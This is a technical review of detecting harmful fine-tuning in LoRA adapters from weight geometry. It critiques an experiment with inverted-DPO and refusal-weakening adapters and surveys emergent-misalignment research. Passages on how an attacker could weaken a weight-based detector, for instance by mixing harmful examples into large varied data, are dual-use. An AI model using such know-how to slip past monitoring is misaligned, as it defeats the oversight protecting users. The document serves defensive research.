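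A covariance-adjusted cosine between the probes accounted for 98% of the variation in AUC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. When Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte repeated the comparison on other models, layers and subjects, the adjusted cosine always accounted for at least 93%, while the plain one fell as low as 6%. Their adjusted cosine also includes variation between the two classes, which makes its relation to AUC nearly linear. With the within-class version used here, the relation is S-shaped, as the formula implies, and a straight line accounts for only 83% of the variation.

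These results support the geometric account, but they don't show that adapter features behave the same way. They also can't be used to predict transfer to an unseen objective, because computing the cosine requires labelled examples from that objective.

If a detector trained on A fails on B, A and B may still have a common signature. In the probe experiments, one probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so a single direction worked for all of them, even where probes trained on single datasets failed. The same can happen in the model of three clouds. If A and B are both at distance 4 with a cosine of 0.3, a rule that weights both shifts equally has an AUC of 0.99 on each. Even at a cosine of −0.5, where the rule for A inverts on B, the joint rule has an AUC of 0.92 on each.

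### Shortcuts in the training set

The shift δA includes every difference between the altered training adapters and the benign ones, whether or not it relates to harm. For example, the harmful adapters in a collection might also have been trained for longer. If harm shifts them by 1 unit of benign variation and the extra training shifts them by 4 units in a perpendicular direction, the best rule depends mostly on training length and has an AUC of 0.998. On adapters with the same harm but ordinary training length, its AUC falls to 0.57, although a rule that used only the harm direction would reach 0.76. With the halfway threshold, the detector would also flag 97% of harmless adapters that had the same extra training.

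Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such rules shortcuts, meaning rules that do well on standard tests but fail when conditions change. In their toy example, a network was trained to tell stars from moons on images in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. It learned the locations, and did no better than guessing once location no longer predicted the shape. They also describe a pneumonia classifier that did surprisingly poorly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

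A shortcut can also cause an inversion. In a simulation from *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a classifier could use an object's shape or its colour. Colour matched the label 98% of the time in training and 2% of the time in the test. The classifier's accuracy fell from close to 99% in training to 14% in the test, while a classifier that could use only shape stayed near 85% in both. An ordinary test on held-out training data would not have revealed the problem, because a random split preserves the link between colour and label.

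### More features than adapters

The formula assumes that the detector knows δA and Σ exactly. In practice it estimates them from the training adapters, and with many features the estimates are poor. Zhang gives the average size of the error for Gaussian clouds. With k features, n₁ adapters in one group and n₂ in the other, the squared distance that the training set appears to show averages

ν / (ν − k − 1) × [d² + k(n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂)], where ν = n₁ + n₂ − 2.

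If ten features carry no information (d = 0) and 23 training adapters, as many as Paul had, are split 12 to 11, the apparent distance is about 1.9, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.91 on the training set. With the 20 features and 500 calibration adapters of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, a true distance of 4 is inflated only slightly, to 4.1.

Adding features can therefore worsen classification. In an illustration from *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013), only the first ten of 1,000 features distinguish two groups. The groups still separate well with 40 features, but with 200 the accumulated noise outweighs the signal. *Fast rate of convergence in high dimensional linear discriminant analysis* (2009) proves that Fisher's rule doesn't converge on the best possible rule, however large the dataset becomes, when the number of examples per feature stays below a constant smaller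 than 1.

Testing on held-out adapters can show that a detector has learned only noise, but not which of several successful rules it has learned. Paul's detector computes at least six features for each of 56 matrices, or at least 336 in total. With 23 training adapters, the coefficients could change in at least 313 independent ways without altering any training score, yet such changes could alter the scores of B adapters. Paul's regression chooses among these possible coefficients by penalizing large ones, which makes the list of coefficients a weighted sum of the training adapters' feature lists. Any part of B's shift that is perpendicular to all of those lists, however large, has no effect on the score.

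D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use the term underspecification for cases where the same training procedure can return many classifiers that do equally well on familiar data but differ on other data. They found it in applications from medical imaging to language processing, where changing only the random seed could produce such differences. On a tumour-detection dataset in Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), *Accuracy on the Line*, models with 95% accuracy on tissue from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% accuracy on tissue from an unseen hospital.

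D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a conflict between the training data and the intended use, which should give identically trained classifiers the same defect. To tell the two apart in an adapter detector, one can retrain it on several random subsets of the training adapters and test each version on B. If the AUCs vary widely, the original result depended partly on which adapters happened to be in the training set. If they are all low, a shortcut or an unfavourable angle is more likely.

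### Unequal spread and curved boundaries

Harmful adapters may also vary more, or less, than benign ones. Zhang notes that when two Gaussian groups have unequal covariances, the best boundary between them is curved, so even the best linear rule is suboptimal. In an extreme case, B leaves a feature's average unchanged but makes its standard deviation five times as large, so any linear rule has an AUC of 0.5. A rule that flags both unusually high and unusually low values would catch 61% of B adapters at a false-positive rate of 1%. But a curved boundary that closely surrounds A can miss a B that a straight boundary would have caught.

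Logistic regression can also do badly at the chosen threshold when measurements vary more in one group than in the other. Meisner and colleagues simulated three medical measurements, two of which varied by different amounts in patients and healthy people. At a false-positive rate of 20%, logistic regression detected 18% of patients, fewer than the 20% that random flagging would detect. Directly maximising AUC raised the detection rate to 24%, and maximising the detection rate at that false-positive rate raised it to 34%.

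### Why success on A cannot settle the matter

Miller and colleagues studied distribution shift, a difference between training and test data, in more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers. They found that on many new datasets, accuracy rose predictably with accuracy on the original one. Their mathematical explanation also uses Gaussian clouds. It assumes that the difference between the classes in the new data is a multiple of the old difference plus a random shift chosen independently of the classifier. It therefore assumes the overlap between old and new differences that a detector's user needs to establish. If the new objective kept none of the old difference, accuracy would stay near 50% however well the detector did on A. The relation can also fail if an attacker who knows the detector chooses the shift.

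A standard result by Ben-David and colleagues, which *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reviews, bounds the error in a new setting by the sum of three terms: the error in the training setting, a measure of how different the data in the two settings look, and the combined error of the best single classifier for both. A perfect score on A reduces only the first term. In the example with a cosine of 0.3, the third term is also fairly small, because one rule can work for both objectives. But training on A alone doesn't find that rule.

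*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that if two possible targets look identical from the training data but require different predictions, no method that uses only those data can guarantee a low error on both. For example, a collection of benign and A adapters is equally compatible with B's weight shift having a cosine of 0.6 or −0.5 with A's. Predicting transfer therefore requires either examples of B or a reason to expect that training towards different harms shifts the weights in similar directions.

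## What a training objective leaves in the weights

Paul measured how differently two harmful objectives change the weights when the training method stays the same, and fixed the hypotheses and success criteria in advance. The experiment used 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. Each adapter has rank 8 and changes the query and value matrices in all 28 layers. The query matrix helps determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, and the value matrix shapes the information it takes from them.

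| Group | Training | Adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | SFT on the preferred answers, various seeds | 10 |
| Inverted harmlessness | DPO with swapped labels, 50 to 2,000 steps | 8 |
| Inverted helpfulness | DPO with swapped labels, 50 to 2,000 steps | 6 |
| Refusal steering | Vectors that weaken refusal, written into the adapter | 6 |
| Sycophancy steering | Vectors for sycophancy, kept for a later test | 4 |
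| Legacy | DPO adapters from an earlier trial | 4 |

The SFT and DPO adapters were trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of preference judgements, which has separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. The two main DPO groups differ only in which part had its labels swapped. Both used a β of 0.1, a random seed of 42 and 200 examples. Each step used eight examples, so a 2,000-step run went through the 200 examples 80 times.

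### Perfect scores on small test groups

Paul ran a pilot with four inverted-harmlessness and two inverted-helpfulness adapters. The two objectives produced weight changes of the same size after equal numbers of training steps. A classifier that used only size features had an AUC of 0.275 for telling the objectives apart, while one that used only shape features had an AUC of 1.00. Elsewhere Paul writes that shape features were not enough either, which contradicts that result.

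An earlier trial showed that averages over a whole adapter can hide a change. After 600 steps of DPO, the norm, stable rank and effective rank were all within 4% of the benign mean, but a detector that used the features of each matrix separately still separated the groups.

In the main experiment, Paul trained a detector on 23 adapters and tested it on 11. The detector ranked every altered adapter above every benign one. Paul also fitted a classifier to each pair among the benign, inverted-harmlessness, inverted-helpfulness and refusal-steering groups, and all six had an AUC of 1.00. Within each DPO group, the suspicion scores rose with the number of training steps (rank correlation 0.976 for inverted harmlessness and 1.000 for inverted helpfulness).

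Paul then applied principal component analysis to the full weight changes of the DPO adapters, each a list of about 352 million numbers. The method finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The first component accounted for 20.6% of the variation and completely separated the two objectives, but had almost no correlation with the number of steps (−0.056). The second correlated with the number of steps (0.589) but hardly separated the objectives (AUC 0.55). Paul had expected the first component to correlate with training length. The result is better evidence than the classifiers' scores in one respect, because the analysis doesn't use the labels and so can't overfit to them.

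To locate the difference, Paul repeated the classification of the two DPO objectives with one kind of matrix at a time:

| Matrices used | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Query only | 0.50 | 0.00 to 1.00 |
| Value only | 0.83 | 0.25 to 1.00 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 to 1.00 |

Either the query or the value matrices alone were enough to separate benign from altered adapters. Paul concludes that the query matrices show that something changed and the value matrices show what changed. The test group of five adapters is too small to support this. Presumably three had one objective and two had the other, which gives six pairs to compare. An AUC of 0.50 means three pairs were ranked correctly and 0.83 means five were, so the difference between query and value matrices comes from two pairs. A random ranking would get at least five pairs right one time in five, and all six one time in ten. Paul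 acknowledges that the interval of 1.00 to 1.00 is not reassuring, because resampling perfectly separated adapters always gives perfect separation.

Paul's earlier trials also gave different results for the same matrices. In the pilot, the query matrices alone had an AUC of 0.00 for the two objectives. In the trial before that, the value matrices performed at chance in separating benign from DPO adapters, though they later scored 1.00 on the same task.

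Direction features, which compare an adapter's singular vectors with those of the average benign adapter, had the largest coefficients in the detector, on average 10 times those of the shape features and 30 times those of the size features. But a coefficient depends on the scale of its feature, and Paul doesn't mention standardising the features. A norm that ranges from 0 to 10 needs a smaller coefficient than a cosine to have the same effect on the score. The pilot is better evidence that size reveals little about the objective, and Paul reports the same conclusion for the full collection.

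Paul also trained linear probes on the models' activations, and these identified the objective with 100% accuracy at every layer. The probes' directions had a cosine of at most 0.098 with the u vectors of the weight changes, and Paul infers that the two methods provide independent evidence. The low cosine is weak support for that inference because a query matrix converts the model's hidden state into a query with different coordinates, so there was little reason to expect the directions to match.

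### Method, seed and training run

Only one of the six pairwise comparisons, the one between the two DPO objectives, keeps the training method fixed. The comparisons with benign adapters differ in both method and seed, because the benign adapters all come from SFT and have various seeds, while the two main DPO groups all have seed 42. Paul did not make a suitable control, which would be a set of DPO adapters trained on the original labels with the same seed and numbers of steps as the harmful adapters.

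Comparing the two DPO objectives avoids this problem but has another. The eight inverted-harmlessness adapters cover only six different step counts, and Paul doesn't say whether they are separate runs or snapshots of one run. Even separate runs would follow similar paths if they had the same seed and examples, so the adapter at 600 steps may be a continuation of the one at 300. In that case, a random split puts near-copies in both the training and test sets, and the comparison could amount to one training run per objective.

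This would also weaken the result from principal component analysis. If all the adapters for one objective saw the same 200 examples, the first component might separate two sets of examples instead of two objectives. Two DPO runs on different samples of the same harmlessness data might also separate. To rule this out, an experimenter would need to train several adapters per objective, each with its own seed and examples, and show that they group by objective.

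*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the concern more serious. It proves, under simplifying assumptions about training, that a small share of the preference pairs, those that stay difficult throughout training, determines the direction of a DPO update. With only 200 pairs, a handful could account for much of the difference between Paul's two groups.

The number of adapters in the component analysis is also unclear. Paul reports 14 DPO adapters in the method description but 18 in the results. The reported p-values fit 18, which suggests that Paul added the four legacy adapters. These seem to be the ones described in an appendix as trained on inverted harmlessness for 50 to 600 steps. If they came from a separate run, their grouping with the other harmlessness adapters would be a small replication, but this is hard to judge because Paul doesn't give their seed or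 settings.

The main detection test probably also included the legacy adapters, although Paul says the primary analyses did not use them. The test's 23 training and 11 test adapters add up to 34, the whole collection except the four sycophancy adapters.

### The same data with different losses

Other experiments show that the loss can strongly affect the weight changes even when nothing harmful is involved. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) had a strong model write four solutions to each of a set of maths problems and marked each solution right or wrong. They then trained LoRA adapters for a Qwen model on these solutions with six losses. Three of the losses train the model to imitate the solutions, either using all of them, using only the correct ones, or weighting them by correctness. The weight changes from these three had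 cosines of about 0.97 with one another. DPO, which learned from pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution, produced a weight change with a cosine of only about 0.06 to each of them.

Nikolich and colleagues found a similar pattern on Llama-3.2-3B, the model Paul used. SFT and DPO adapters for that model can therefore differ greatly even when both were trained only on maths. A detector trained on Paul's benign SFT adapters and harmful DPO adapters might well flag a harmless DPO adapter.

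The DPO adapters also differed in more than their loss. Their learning rate was ten times lower, and they were trained on about 1,800 pairs, compared with some 75,000 solutions for the other losses. With SFT, a tenfold change in the learning rate alone reduced the cosine to about 0.55. Nikolich and colleagues leave a comparison at equal learning rates to future work. Paul lists the learning rate for the DPO adapters but not for the benign ones, so that experiment could have a similar mismatch.

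The direction of the weight change also depends on whether the model learns from fixed solutions or its own. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. When Nikolich and colleagues applied it to the fixed solutions, the weight change had a cosine of about 0.74 with the one from SFT. When the model generated its own solutions during training, the cosine fell to 0.025. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares GRPO with evolution strategies, which change the weights at random and move towards the changes that score well. The two methods reached similar accuracy, but their weight changes had cosines of about 0.0001.

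Even with the same loss and data, the random seed has a large effect on the weight change. LoRA training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. When Nikolich and colleagues repeated training with a second seed, the two weight changes had a cosine similarity of between 0.07 and 0.36, depending on the learning rate. They differed almost entirely on the input side. The main output directions, u₁, had a cosine similarity of 0.99, while the main input directions, v₁, had one of 0.07.

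Paul's direction features compare u vectors, so they may be fairly robust to the seed. The component analysis uses the whole weight change, so it is more sensitive to it. If Paul had varied the seed, the first component might have separated the models by seed instead of by objective.

Independent runs provide better evidence that the training data leave a recognisable mark. *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.424 between adapters trained with different seeds on the same model and task. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) gives the same figure for a shared task and about 0.014 for different tasks on the same model. Adapters trained on the same task are therefore far more alike than adapters trained on different tasks, even when their seeds differ.

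Preference training can separate objectives in a similar way. In *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), the cosine similarity between the DPO updates for helpfulness and for verbosity was close to zero in most layers.

### Low rank is not a signature of DPO

A low stable rank, which indicates a concentrated weight change, is not enough for a detector to identify DPO, because ordinary training can produce one too. In *Low Stable-Rank Structure in LoRA-DPO Adapters on Pythia 70M–1B*, Basu (2026) trained rank-128 adapters on HH-RLHF for four small models. The DPO adapters had an average stable rank of about 3.6, out of a possible 128. Adapters trained to predict the text of the preferred answers had a similarly low stable rank, and their main directions overlapped with those of the DPO adapters well above chance.

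A companion post, *Adversarial Passes That Killed Claims* (2026), withdraws the related idea that DPO uses directions the base model mostly ignores. The measurements suggested the opposite. In one attention layer of the smallest model, 22% of the DPO update lay outside the base model's leading directions, compared with 31% for ordinary training.

Nikolich and colleagues found that DPO updates were less concentrated than those of the imitation losses, with an effective rank of 24.5 out of a possible 32, compared with about 16 for SFT. This doesn't contradict Basu's result, because stable rank and effective rank can diverge, and the data and settings differed. But whether DPO adapters count as concentrated would depend on the feature measured and the training recipe. In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) report that DPO shifts a model's activations almost entirely along one direction,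 but that doesn't establish the rank of the weight change.

In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that a few large singular values emerged early in training and a long tail of smaller ones remained. They saw this in 12 combinations of model, data and method, including DPO and GRPO. To find out what each part does, they trained two rank-64 DPO adapters, one mainly on tasks with short, direct solutions and the other mainly on tasks that need several steps. They then combined the 16 strongest directions of one adapter with the remaining directions of the other. The mixed adapter behaved most like the one that supplied the strongest directions.

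This suggests that the leading singular vectors carry much of what distinguishes one training set from another. Direction features like Paul's compare these vectors, so a detector fitted to them could learn details of a particular dataset. But the experiment used one adapter per training set, so it doesn't separate the effect of the task from that of the individual run.

### Traces of the subject matter

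Fine-tuning can leave traces in a model that are specific enough to reveal the subject of the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions of each model on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. Because both versions received the same text, any difference must come from the change in weights.

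They then converted the average differences into words. The top results included "stocks" and "investments" for a model trained on risky financial advice, and "Culinary" for one trained on false facts about baking cakes. An AI agent that received this information and could send five prompts identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the information succeeded for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

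The traces showed the subject of the training more clearly than the harm. Six of the models had emergent misalignment, but the agent reliably noticed bad training data or odd behaviour in only three when it had the activation differences alone. A model trained on sound financial advice would presumably also produce "stocks" and "investments". A detector that learned to treat this trace as suspicious would flag harmless finance models and miss models trained on bad medical advice.

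Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by always shifting its activations towards cakes. Removing the shift made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. It also made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text.

Mixing one unrelated text into the training data for every ten fine-tuning examples substantially weakened the traces. With equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the broad purpose of the fine-tuning. The models, particularly a small Llama, also learned the intended false facts less well. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

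These results suggest that Paul's adapters may be easier to tell apart than those in a public repository. Training for up to 80 passes over 200 examples gives a model ample opportunity to overfit. An attacker who mixed harmful examples into a large, varied dataset might leave a much weaker trace in the weights, though perhaps the attack would also be less effective.

### Different objectives can share a component

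A detector trained on one objective can flag models altered by another even when the two objectives leave clearly different marks. Suppose that objectives A and B both shift adapters by 3 units of benign variation in a common direction, and that each adds 3 units in a direction of its own, with all three directions perpendicular. In the Gaussian model of the previous section, a classifier separates A from B with an AUC of 0.999, and a detector trained on A and benign adapters has an AUC of 0.93 on B. Without the common shift, A and B would be just as easy to separate, but the detector's AUC on B would fall to 0.5.

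Subtracting the average B adapter from the average A adapter cancels the common shift, so comparing the two objectives cannot reveal it. Principal component analysis has the same limitation because it normally starts by subtracting the average of all the adapters. Paul's first component therefore shows how the two DPO groups differ, but not what they share.

In *The Geometry of Learning*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) found that the weight changes produced by very different objectives share a component. They continued training a 410-million-weight model from the same checkpoint in three ways: on ordinary text, by SFT and by DPO. They kept the optimiser, batch size and number of steps the same. They then measured how much of the change to the query and key matrices fell in the 50 directions that dominate the layer's inputs. This share was 6.9 times the chance level for ordinary text, 3.5 times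 for SFT and 3.7 times for DPO.

They explain this by how training computes updates. Each update to a weight matrix is a sum of products of an error signal and an input activation. The error signal depends on the objective, but the same model processing similar text has similar input activations under any objective. The DPO version had barely learned the preferences (46% to 55% accuracy), so the experiment shows that all three objectives produce the pattern, but not how their effects differ.

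A detector of harmful fine-tuning could not use this component, because benign training produces it too. The detector needs a component that harmful objectives share and benign fine-tuning does not produce. Paul's adapters would allow a partial test, in which a detector trained on the benign and inverted-harmlessness groups is applied to the inverted-helpfulness group. Paul does not report such a test, and without benign DPO adapters, a detector could pass it just by recognising DPO.

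## What different harmful objectives have in common

In emergent misalignment, training on quite different narrow datasets leads to similar broad misbehaviour. This makes it the most promising place to look for an objective-general signature, a change to the weights that harmful objectives share and benign fine-tuning does not produce. Most of the experiments use the same three datasets, which Turner and colleagues released in 2025: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up extreme sports.

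### Shared directions in activations

To find a misalignment direction, researchers average a model's activations on misaligned answers and subtract the average on aligned ones. Soligo and colleagues did this in 2025 for models trained on different datasets. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that most pairs of the resulting directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8.

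Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured how training on each of the three datasets shifted the activations of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. The shifts had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. To look for the origin of this shift, Nadaf ran the original model on identical answers twice, once after a system prompt (instructions placed ahead of a conversation) that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations defined a small "persona subspace". Removing it from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace left the rate at 27.5%. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

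This is good evidence that the subspace matters for emergent misalignment, although removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. It is weaker evidence for a detectable signature, because three models trained on sound advice about medicine, finance and sport might also shift their activations in similar directions. A comparison with random adapters can't rule that out.

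In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared components instead of shared directions. They trained a small Qwen model on each dataset and ranked 368 attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each move information between positions. A head ranked highly if copying its output from the misaligned model into the original one moved the activations towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. The top heads all came from six layers with 96 heads in total. Three random sets of five heads from those 96 would share about 0.014 heads on average.

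The overlap is less surprising than this calculation suggests, because Haseeb and Tahir estimated every direction from the same 50 pairs of answers, all written by the medical model. Their interventions are more convincing. Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. Each reduction was larger than that from any of ten random replacements in the same layers. Copying the outputs of the three shared heads from one misaligned model into another recovered between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers.

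A weight-based detector might not detect these heads. A head's output depends on its weights and on the activations it receives from earlier layers, so it can matter greatly to the misalignment even if fine-tuning barely changed its weights.

### Looking for the common part in the weights

Two weight changes can have the same effect on activations without resembling each other. For example, one adapter might change the weights by ΔW₁ = uv₁ᵀ and another by ΔW₂ = uv₂ᵀ, where v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. The two weight changes, flattened into vectors, have a cosine similarity of 0. But if a typical input has a component of 2 along both v₁ and v₂, each adapter adds 2u to the output.

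Nikolich and colleagues' two random seeds gave roughly this pattern, so features based on u vectors, like Paul's, might show a similarity that is hard to see in the whole weight change. The similarity may not appear in the u vectors either, because later layers transform whatever an adapter adds. *The Spectral Geometry of Misalignment* (Gupta, 2026) cites a cosine of only about 0.04 between the direction of a misaligning adapter and the activation direction that controls the misbehaviour.

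In Nadaf's experiments on the weights, preventing updates along the persona subspace barely changed the rate of misaligned answers, which was 26.6% with the restriction and 26.7% without it. These runs trained fewer matrices than the activation experiments did. In finished models, 0.3% of the weight change lay along the subspace, and subtracting that part did not remove the misalignment.

Nadaf had more success with an eight-dimensional subspace built from the misaligned models' own weight changes. Fine-tuning concentrated its update in that subspace about a hundred times more than chance would predict. Gupta also cites a 2025 study by Arturi and colleagues, which found that the weight changes from different emergent-misalignment tasks lie in a common low-dimensional subspace. However, a detector must distinguish these updates from those of benign fine-tuning, which are also far from random.

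Another of Nadaf's measurements is the cosine between the first training step on each of several datasets and the weight change that would most increase the model's preference for misaligned answers. The cosine was 0.0192 for insecure code, 0.0233 for ordinary, harmless chat and about 0.000003 for a random direction. Judged against chance, both datasets push the model strongly towards misalignment, and a detector that relied on this cosine would rank the harmless chat as more suspicious than the insecure code.

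In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) scored each weight by how much setting it to zero would reduce the probability of misaligned answers. They excluded weights that ordinary tasks need and zeroed the highest-scoring of the rest before fine-tuning. This reduced emergent misalignment on all three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Zeroing weights chosen using one dataset often reduced the misalignment that another caused, while zeroing random weights did not. The experiment identifies weights in the starting model that misalignment depends on, but it doesn't measure whether fine-tuning changes those weights in a similar way each time, which a detector would need.

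### Contrastive weight directions

Fierro and Roger, whose work Orgad and colleagues cite as evidence of shared misalignment directions in the weights, construct such a direction by fine-tuning two copies of a model. One copy learns from answers that the model gave under a system prompt asking for a trait, such as evil. The other learns from answers given under a prompt asking for the opposite trait. Training leaves out the system prompts, so each copy has to absorb the behaviour into its weights. If θ⁺ and θ⁻ are the resulting weights, the contrastive weight direction is

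w = θ⁺ − θ⁻.

Subtracting the second fine-tune's weight change from the first's gives a direction, w, without the effects that the two have in common. If the first changes the weights by g + e and the second by g − e, where g is the general effect of the training and e is the effect of the trait, then w = 2e. Adding a multiple of w to a model's weights strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens it. In tests with multiple-choice questions about ethical conduct, a direction for evil in the weights generalised better than one in the activations.

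Fierro and Roger monitor another model built on the same base by computing the cosine between its total weight change and w. They tested this on models trained on emergent-misalignment datasets and models trained on control datasets. With a few exceptions, the cosine distinguished the two groups. They tried evil directions from two sources: the emergent-misalignment datasets themselves and a set of personality questions. The direction from personality questions is better evidence for a signature shared across objectives, because those questions have little in common with bad medical advice. Comparing against models trained on control datasets is also a more relevant test than comparing against random adapters.

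The method works without a prompt that makes the model misbehave, but someone has to describe a trait in a system prompt, so it could miss kinds of harmful training that nobody thought to describe. Fierro and Roger also consider a single, possibly unreliable number a weak basis for action.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* reports a related measurement on a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. It estimates a persona axis from activations and calculates how strongly each weight change concentrates on that axis, relative to a random baseline.

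| Training method | Insecure code | Secure code |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 3.68 | 1.71 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.43 | 1.45 |

With LoRA, the harmful data left a larger trace than the benign control, but with full fine-tuning the two were indistinguishable. The fully fine-tuned model also showed almost no emergent misalignment (0.34% of answers, compared with 3.41% for LoRA), so in this case the trace and the broad misbehaviour were both missing. A detector that relied on this trace would still fail to flag the fully fine-tuned model as trained to write insecure code. The axis came from LoRA models trained on that code, so the experiment doesn't test a new objective.

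### Where the common direction stops

The three advice datasets could be similar partly because they share a format, in which people ask for advice and receive bad answers. Li and colleagues compared them with other data that cause emergent misalignment, using two models with about 32 billion weights each. These other data included aesthetic examples, which express unpopular tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The researchers also rewrote the medical and aesthetic examples as programming tasks without changing their content.

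| Model | Datasets compared | Average cosine of misalignment directions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

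Medical advice resembles statements of odd taste more than it resembles the same advice in code form, so format accounts for much of the similarity. The code versions also produced about half as much misalignment on average.

Removing a misalignment direction derived from a different objective can make a model more misaligned. In the Olmo medical model, removing the model's own misalignment direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.28%. Li and colleagues conclude that a common linear representation of emergent misalignment may not exist across all settings. These results also concern activation directions, and a detector based on weights might separate similar from dissimilar objectives differently.

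Hunter, in a draft posted on the online forum LessWrong, compared steering vectors from six misaligned versions of an 8-billion-weight Llama model. The models came from three research groups and formed three clusters:

- Two models trained separately on bad medical advice had a cosine of 0.853.
- The financial and sports models had a cosine of 0.746.
- The third cluster contained a model trained on helpful answers full of profanity and one trained on malicious data.

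Similarities between clusters were near zero or negative. The average medical vector and the average vector of the profanity and malicious models were 100.2 degrees apart, slightly more than perpendicular. According to the draft's introduction, a shared component explains 60% to 80% of the similarity structure, alongside domain-specific parts. But according to its abstract and results, there is no shared core, and the apparent common structure comes from the separation between clusters. The reported angles support the second account.

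Hunter's profanity and malicious vectors were 57% to 64% effective on the models of Turner's group, but that group's vectors were only 12% to 15% effective on Hunter's models. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't explain this difference. The size of the effect must also depend on the receiving model or on how each group trained its models. The result shows that nearly perpendicular vectors can both increase misbehaviour in a model.

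Hunter's clusters also conflict with the other studies. Medical and financial advice are close together in the Qwen and Olmo models but belong to separate clusters in the Llama model. Which objectives resemble one another may therefore depend on the base model or on how researchers extract the directions.

### Nearly perpendicular safety corrections

The most direct evidence against a common direction in the weights seems to come from Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, who want to repair adapters that lack safety training. For each of eight professional fields, they trained two adapters for a Qwen model. The "unsafe" adapter learned from the field's data alone, and the "safe" one learned from the same data plus examples of refusing harmful requests. The safety correction for a field is the difference between their weight changes:

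Δ = ΔW(safe) − ΔW(unsafe).

The researchers compared the corrections for every pair of fields, one matrix at a time. The cosine similarities averaged 0.028 over 5,488 comparisons, and none exceeded 0.30. They conclude that the change that makes a medical adapter safe is almost unrelated to the one that makes a legal adapter safe, so no single fixed correction can repair both.

The unsafe adapters, however, did not have a harmful training objective. They learned ordinary professional material, and they complied with harmful requests because neither the base model nor the adapters had been trained to refuse. The corrections therefore show how refusal training changes an adapter in different fields, rather than how the effects of two harmful objectives compare. A detector of harmful fine-tuning might rightly treat all these unsafe adapters as benign.

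For comparison, Arazzi and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.207 between an unsafe adapter and its own safe version. That figure compares two whole adapters, while 0.028 compares two differences between adapters, so 0.207 is not an upper limit for 0.028. At a cosine of 0.207, the difference between the safe and unsafe weight changes is at least 98% as large as the unsafe change, whatever the size of the safe one. The "correction" therefore replaces most of the adapter, and it includes changes specific to the field and the individual training run as well as the effect of safety data.

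Near-perpendicular weight changes are also common in fine-tuning unrelated to safety. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) reports cosines near zero between adapters trained separately on two sets of maths problems. A low cosine between two harmful adapters would not be unusual either.

A low cosine does not rule out detection either. Suppose each correction has a common part and a perpendicular part of its own. A cosine of 0.028 then means that the common part is about 17% as long as the whole correction, because 0.17² ≈ 0.028. Whether a detector could use a common part of that size depends on how much benign adapters vary along it, so the covariance-adjusted angle between shifts matters more than the plain angle.

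The activations in the same study were much more consistent than the weights. Arazzi and colleagues measured how far repairing an adapter moved activations along the direction that distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts in the base model. Repair moved them by 36.7 units on plain harmful requests and by only 6.1 on harmless questions from the adapter's field. Adapters can therefore regain similar refusal behaviour through different changes to their weights. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) also uses activation directions, for traits such as honesty and power-seeking.

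### Concentration instead of direction

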